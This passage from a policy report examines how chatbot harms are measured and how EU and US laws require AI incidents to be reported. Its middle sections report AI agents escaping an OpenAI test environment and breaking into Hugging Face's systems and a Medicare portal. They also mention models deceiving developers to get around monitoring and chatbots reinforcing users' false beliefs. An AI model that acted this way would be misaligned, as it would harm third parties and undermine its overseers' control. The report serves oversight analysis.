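3. Assume that chatbots respond poorly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

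The second step applies a percentage published in October 2025 to every week since January 2024. The estimated number of conversations therefore tripled only because the number of users did. If chatbots had slowly been making a larger share of their users suicidal, the estimate would have been the same.

The percentages in the third step come from tests on conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI says that these error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the true number of poor responses is probably much lower than 4 million. If the real rates were a tenth of the test rates in both years, there would have been 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals.

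The trend is less secure if other chatbots did not improve along with ChatGPT, whose share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. The table divides 2025 into periods, using the same inputs. The last column assumes that other chatbots had 40% of conversations and kept responding poorly in 60% of theirs:

| Period in 2025 | Conversations | Poor responses if all chatbots improved | Poor responses if only ChatGPT improved |
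|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.5 million | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| August and September | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |
| October to December | 4.4 million | 0.4 million | 1.3 million |

If ChatGPT was the only chatbot that improved, there were about 5.5 million poor responses in 2025 and the harm rate was 44%. That is still below 60%, so chatbots still became safer per conversation under this assumption.

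The change in total harm by the end of 2025 is much less clear. If all chatbots improved, poor responses fell to about 120,000 a month in the last quarter, below the 2024 average of 200,000. If only ChatGPT improved, there were still about 430,000 a month, hardly fewer than before August. Annual totals don't show this difference, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A supervisor would need monthly figures from the other companies. The most important missing figures are those for the companion apps most popular with teenagers, because designers make these apps agreeable and engaging.

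The researchers' simulation, which reflects some of this uncertainty, gave a 58.6% probability that use rose while the harm rate fell, 9.8% that both rose, and 31.6% that the trends could not be classified. These probabilities depend on rough judgments that the harm estimates were accurate to within a factor of two and the exposure estimates to within a factor of 1.5.

News databases could not have settled the question. Of the 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were general stories. One general story was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of being suicidal, so a company that discloses more can add to the incident count. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed general stories and duplicates, the rise was from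 one case to three.

### How Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harms that develop more gradually than those from a dangerous answer. They used Clio, a tool in which an AI model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Clio then groups similar answers, discards groups that are too small, and shows researchers only totals and summaries.

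They applied it to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

- distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms that the government is spying on someone
- distorted value judgments, as when a user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person
- distorted actions, as when a user sends word for word the personal messages that Claude writes

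Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them.

These ratings measure the potential for harm, but some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message written by Claude and regretted it. The real figures are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message may never tell Claude. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they saw no reason to complain.

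Averages for the whole service can hide a growing problem. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development conversations make up around 40% of use. If relationship conversations are 5% of the total and have an 8% risk rate, while all others have a 1% rate, the average is 1.35%. If the risk rate for relationship conversations then rises to 12% while their share of use halves, the average falls to about 1.28%.

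The researchers looked for a trend in conversations on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk seemed to rise, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the researchers do not conclude that these caused the increase. Different kinds of users may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

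Repeating the random sample would measure the trend better. A one-week sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 severe cases of distorted beliefs, which is enough to detect a rise of about 11% between two such samples.

With samples this large, keeping ratings consistent is a bigger problem than chance variation. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level except when the human's rating was "severe". If Anthropic used a newer model next year and it drew the line between mild and moderate slightly lower, the result would look like growing harm. Anthropic could check for this by having both models rate the same conversations, much as bank supervisors wanted old and new risk models to run side by side.

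The study examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, which is its most serious limitation for detecting slow harms. If someone asks Claude every evening for a year how to reply to a friend, each conversation might rate as mild or harmless, even if by the end of the year the person no longer trusts themselves to write to anyone.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic chose what that study would measure. In a 2026 pilot, it let three outside groups design their own studies with the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group received an analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could object to their findings only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential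 information or accuracy.

The pilot shows that outsiders can study private conversations without reading them, though doing so was slow and expensive. One weakness for measuring harm is that the results depend on how researchers word their questions, and nobody can check the answers against the conversations. The researchers practised on a public collection of chats, but these were more casual than real Claude conversations, and some questions that had worked well on them gave misleading results on the real ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem even where nothing went wrong.

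The privacy protections seem to have worked. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. However, they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program, so Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group.

A higher minimum count for reporting a harm will protect people better but may hide rare harms. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm that occurs in 0.018% of them would appear about 45 times. If the minimum were 50, the results would omit it. Larger samples would solve this problem but would require more computing.

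Privacy is harder to protect when research follows the same people over time. Each study in the pilot used a new random sample, which makes it difficult to identify someone by combining results. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its protections before supporting research that tracked the same users. But a company could do the tracking itself and release only aggregate figures, such as the share of people whose conversations showed dependence in January and again in June. Amsterdam used a similar arrangement when its staff ran journalists' fairness tests on welfare records. The supervisor would still need a way to check the company's work, since Anthropic selected the groups, paid for the analysis and reviewed the results before the researchers saw them.

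### What trials, surveys and Reddit posts add

Transcript analysis cannot show whether a user has stopped meeting friends, so someone has to ask the user. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Among these users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions and 6% spent less. Most of them therefore do not seem to have replaced their friends, but a single survey cannot show whether the 6% saw less of their friends because of the chatbot or were already isolated.

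Repeating the survey would show whether that group is growing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%, each survey would need about 2,550 teenagers who use AI companions. Even then, other causes of isolation could explain a rise.

A randomised trial can separate cause from effect. In one that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran on chatbots' psychological effects, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Trials of this kind are also too small to study rare crises. If OpenAI's 0.15% rate applied to 1,000 participants, only one or two would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

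Chatbot companies are in a much better position to run such trials because they already assign users at random to new versions. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its trial to measure ratings and usage. It could also have left a random group on the old version and surveyed both groups six months later about sleep, friendships and mood. About 6,300 answers from each group would be enough to detect a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation, too small for any individual to notice. Many users would ignore the survey, and those in crisis might be the least likely to reply. But the comparison would cover users' lives outside the chat, which the company's other data leave out.

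People also tell one another online about harms from AI. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that seemed to describe harms from AI or distress about them. The model then sorted these posts into 12 categories and 47 narrower types. One growing concern was grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, which a company looking only for dangerous answers would probably miss.

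The method works better for discovering harms than for counting them. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected, 30% did not describe an AI harm. They report that the model found 97% of harm posts, but this comes from a test with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. The reported scores imply that about one of the 50 rejected posts was a mistake. If 2% of all 5.1 million rejected posts were mistakes, the model missed about 100,000 and found only 80% of harm posts. (With only 50 rejected posts checked, the true figure could be much higher or lower.)

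The selection of forums may also exaggerate growth. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts in May and June 2026, then looked back to the start of 2025. A forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but had few by May 2026 would be left out.

Reddit users are also more likely than the general population to be young, male, American and highly educated, as Rowe and colleagues point out. And someone who has become isolated without realising it will not write a post about it. The posts are most useful for suggesting questions for surveys and transcript studies.

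### What California will require companies to report

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, and its reporting duties start on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, but excludes some products, such as bots used only for customer service. Companies must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

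Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), each company must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report containing:

- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
- its protocols for preventing chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions

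The office will publish data from the reports. The protocols can be useful for checking that a company has a plan. Anthropic, for example, has published one that describes how it assesses the risk of suicide. But a protocol can stay the same for years while its results get worse, so only the number of referrals can reveal a trend. If each person receives one referral a week, that number is

referrals = users × share expressing suicidal thoughts × share of those whom the chatbot recognises

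Suppose a company has 10 million weekly users:

| | Users expressing suicidal thoughts | Share recognised | Referrals a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 15,000 | 80% | 12,000 |
| Twice as many users | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts become twice as common | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 |
| They become twice as common, and the chatbot recognises half as many | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 |

In the last row, the number of referrals has not changed, but 18,000 people a week get no referral, compared with 3,000 at first. A company that improved its detector could also appear to have a growing problem. And the count does not show what else the chatbot wrote, so a conversation in which it displayed a helpline number and then encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts would still count as a referral.

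SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not require them to report the measurements. The report must include only the information listed in the law. This keeps users' personal details from being sent to the state, but it also excludes the number of users and the share of people the detector misses, neither of which would identify anyone. The Office of Suicide Prevention could ask companies to publish these figures separately, though the law would not require them to.

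The reports will also arrive late. A referral in January 2026 will appear in a report at least 18 months later, as part of a total for the whole year.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's governor signed further laws to protect children online in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. SB 1119, one of that year's bills on companion chatbots, proposed amending SB 243's provisions on safeguards, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The bill's official summary mentions no change to the section on annual reports.

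## Serious-incident laws and the harms below their thresholds

Companion-chatbot companies in California will have to report their crisis referrals every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the main laws on AI incidents require a company to report only when an event is serious enough, and a slow harm may never produce such an event.

### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, welfare and medical devices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power.

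| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually a national authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | Mostly December 2027 or August 2028 |
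| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Separate rules cover some products, including medical devices and driverless cars.

Both EU duties use the same definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

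- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The two state laws, and a similar one in Illinois that also starts in January 2027, share a narrower definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

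OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, lists some of their promises, such as reporting cyber incidents and reassessing risks after a serious incident. The code sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay", such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

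### What the EU changed in 2026

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and welfare, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. However, Digital Policy Alert lists monitoring and incident reporting as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for many of those products. This may be because these two duties are in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements. If Digital Policy Alert is right, manufacturers must already monitor whether their products comply with requirements that do not yet apply.

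Under the monitoring duty in Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amended text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, instead calls for guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the obligations begin for providers of hiring and welfare systems, and they will not have to use the template.

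Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This should make it easier to notice when the same fault occurs in several countries.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach harmed another company and attracted worldwide attention, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

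Arnold and Llerena explain why the threshold was hard to meet. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking skill and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

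The law therefore requires a company to settle difficult questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to provide the information needed to answer such questions. OpenAI published an account anyway and let outsiders investigate, so the public learned a good deal about this breach. But that depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on Hugging Face having disclosed the attack first.

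### Did OpenAI have to notify the EU?

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

One dispute is whether the breach was severe enough to be reportable. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that it killed or injured nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so it arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

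The other dispute is over whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and at least one of the models in the breach was unreleased. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus. He said the Act is modelled on product law and so relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market.

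OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office considered it insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office could open formal cases in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These cases might settle the scope of the AI Act.

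In the meantime, companies decide for themselves what to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, a software repository. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this but said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

### A slow harm under each definition

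The Hugging Face breach was an event with a date and a victim. Suppose instead that a welfare agency uses an AI model to decide applications and refuses 5,000 people a month, 200 of them wrongly. Then employers gradually change how they report wages, which makes the model less accurate, and the number of wrongful refusals grows by 20 each month. After a year the agency is wrongly refusing 440 people a month, and the increase has affected 1,560 people in total, each of whom received an ordinary refusal letter.

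Under the EU definition, this might count as a "malfunctioning". Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples. But the malfunction must also lead to one of the four listed results. Losing a few weeks of benefits causes hardship, but it seldom causes provable "serious harm to a person's health", and the words "a person's" make it difficult to count the hardship of 1,560 people together. No individual's loss is likely to be serious harm to property either.

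The fundamental-rights part of the definition is the most likely to cover the extra refusals, because it does not contain the word "serious". The refusals could break EU discrimination law if they fell mainly on one ethnic group, but it would be harder to argue that they breached a fundamental right if they were spread evenly. A provider could only tell these cases apart by comparing outcomes across groups.

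Even a reportable harm can go unreported, because the reporting deadlines depend on what the provider knows. They start once the provider becomes aware of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A provider that never checks its model's refusals may never learn enough for the deadlines to start.

The state laws exclude the welfare harm much sooner. They don't apply if a small company trained the model. If a frontier developer trained it, only the category for catastrophic harm could apply, because the refusals cause no bodily injury and the model isn't deceiving anyone. At $2,000 per person, the extra refusals cost $3.1 million in the first year, and it would take more than 500,000 of them to pass $1 billion. Even then, SB 53 counts only damage from "a single incident", and hundreds of thousands of separate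 decisions are hard to describe as one.

The EU's code of practice wouldn't help much either, because it focuses on systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

### Would the monitoring duty catch it?

Article 72 is more promising because it requires providers to keep monitoring even when nothing seems wrong. But the Act does not prescribe a method of analysis. A provider could track system failures, complaints and applicants' characteristics, and see no change in any of them while wrongful refusals doubled.

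Reviewing a random sample of refusals would work better, although it would take time. The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using the same formula as for hiring audits. The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the provider reviewed an equally large sample before the rise began.

| Months since the rise began | Wrongful share of refusals | Extra people wrongly refused so far | Refusals to review in each sample |
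|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1% | 120 | 5,300 |
| 6 | 6.3% | 420 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 8.4% | 1,560 | 470 |

After three months, reviewers would have to read nearly every refusal. After a year, reading 470 would be enough, but 1,560 people would already have suffered. As with gradual chatbot updates, comparing each month only with the previous one would probably never raise an alarm.

The provider also needs the agency's help, because the agency holds the applications and knows which refusals it later reversed. Article 72 mentions data from the organisations that use a system but leaves it to the provider to obtain that data.

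If the provider does all this and finds the rise, it must fix the system if it no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirement, but the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not a fixed minimum. The provider doesn't have to send its monitoring results to a supervisor routinely, so the finding may stay in the company's files until an authority asks for it, unless the rise qualifies as a serious incident or the system presents a risk that the Act requires the provider to disclose.

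The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office request information on its own initiative, even before it opens an investigation, when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. A company can decline a simple request but not a formal decision, and it risks a fine if it gives misleading answers to either. This power is more useful against slow harms than the duty to report serious incidents because it doesn't depend on a serious event, but the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

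### A study of 480 documented incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether organisations already do what these laws require. They used software to search AI Incident Database reports on 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for keywords suggesting that an organisation had met the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law or a voluntary US framework.

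In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among incidents serious enough for Article 73 to be relevant, they found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9%. Organisations had withdrawn or suspended the system in 57.5% of all incidents, but mostly after outside pressure.

The researchers call many of these incidents "non-compliant", which is misleading. Providers of high-risk systems had no duty under Articles 72 and 73 for most or all of the period, and many of the organisations were outside the EU. News stories rarely describe a company's internal monitoring, so a lack of evidence of monitoring may reflect what journalists chose to write about. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot replace a legal judgment.

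Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders found the other 456. The researchers rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. But much of this gap follows from their method, because they used how an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring. The database also misses problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

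Supervisors therefore can't learn from the study how common good monitoring is, but it suggests that the public record contains little evidence of monitoring even after a failure becomes known.

### Proposals for filling the gap

Stein and colleagues propose that governments combine three kinds of data: where organisations have adopted a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what happens as a result. In the welfare example, a supervisor would learn that ten agencies use the same model, how many decisions were made, and how many refusals were wrong. The supervisor could then calculate a harm rate and look for the same rise in all ten agencies.

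Most of the specific data points on the list, such as a model's number of users and its use by sector, measure exposure. To find the wrongful refusals, the supervisor would also need outcome data from the agencies.

Other proposals would widen incident reporting. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, the Stanford policy brief, is part of a movement to copy the systems used for drugs and medical devices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries and discusses combining compulsory reports of events above a threshold with a voluntary channel for other events. A voluntary channel could collect complaints from people who were refused benefits. But it would share the weakness of the drug reports on rofecoxib, because most of these people would not know that the model had made a mistake.

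GovAI wants companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach. They would help the welfare applicants less, because a gradual rise in mistakes produces no distinct event to report as a near miss or to trigger an investigation.

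GovAI also recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. This would be more useful if it also applied to welfare agencies and other organisations that use AI. An investigator who learns of a slow harm a year after it began needs records of the decisions made before it started. If the agency has deleted them, the investigator has no baseline to compare later decisions against.

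Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York should consider how independently a model acts, what tools it can use and where organisations deploy it, as well as the computing power used to train it. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of a freely downloadable model usually cannot see how others use it. These changes would extend reporting to small models that make important decisions, which the state laws do not currently cover.

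Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports for many matters that don't need an urgent response. They are mainly concerned with powerful unreleased models, but regular reporting also suits slow harms, because a company has to send the figures even if it believes nothing has happened.

### Objections to wider reporting

The most immediate objection is the burden on companies. Latham & Watkins describe the Commission's draft incident form as extensive and its deadlines as short. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a brief notice first and for details once the company has dealt with the emergency. An organisation that already stores its decisions electronically could also produce regular figures with little extra work. Checking whether those decisions were right takes more work, but a random sample would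 limit it, and a small provider could report less often.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A supervisor could receive figures on a model's use in confidence and publish only totals, much as Britain's statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies. The number of wrongful refusals would embarrass a company more than it would help a rival, so there is less reason to keep it secret. Stein and colleagues warn that complete confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety.

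If thresholds are vague and fines are high, companies may protect themselves by reporting everything. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the office received 10,000 reports a year and each took two hours to read, reading them would take more than a third of the unit's working time, and important reports could easily get lost.

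So far, however, late and missing reports have been a more visible problem. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Matias and Zhang write that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Requiring companies to describe only serious events, and to report regular counts of routine decisions, would reduce both problems because companies would not need to decide whether each small mistake was an incident.

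Supervisors would still have to analyse the counts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to provide the expertise and investment needed to oversee AI agents, and the same shortage would affect oversight of other AI systems. Under the EU's amendment, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources and can recover enforcement costs from companies that break certain rules. But it can recover costs only when it finds a violation, so this money does not cover the routine comparisons that would reveal a slow harm.
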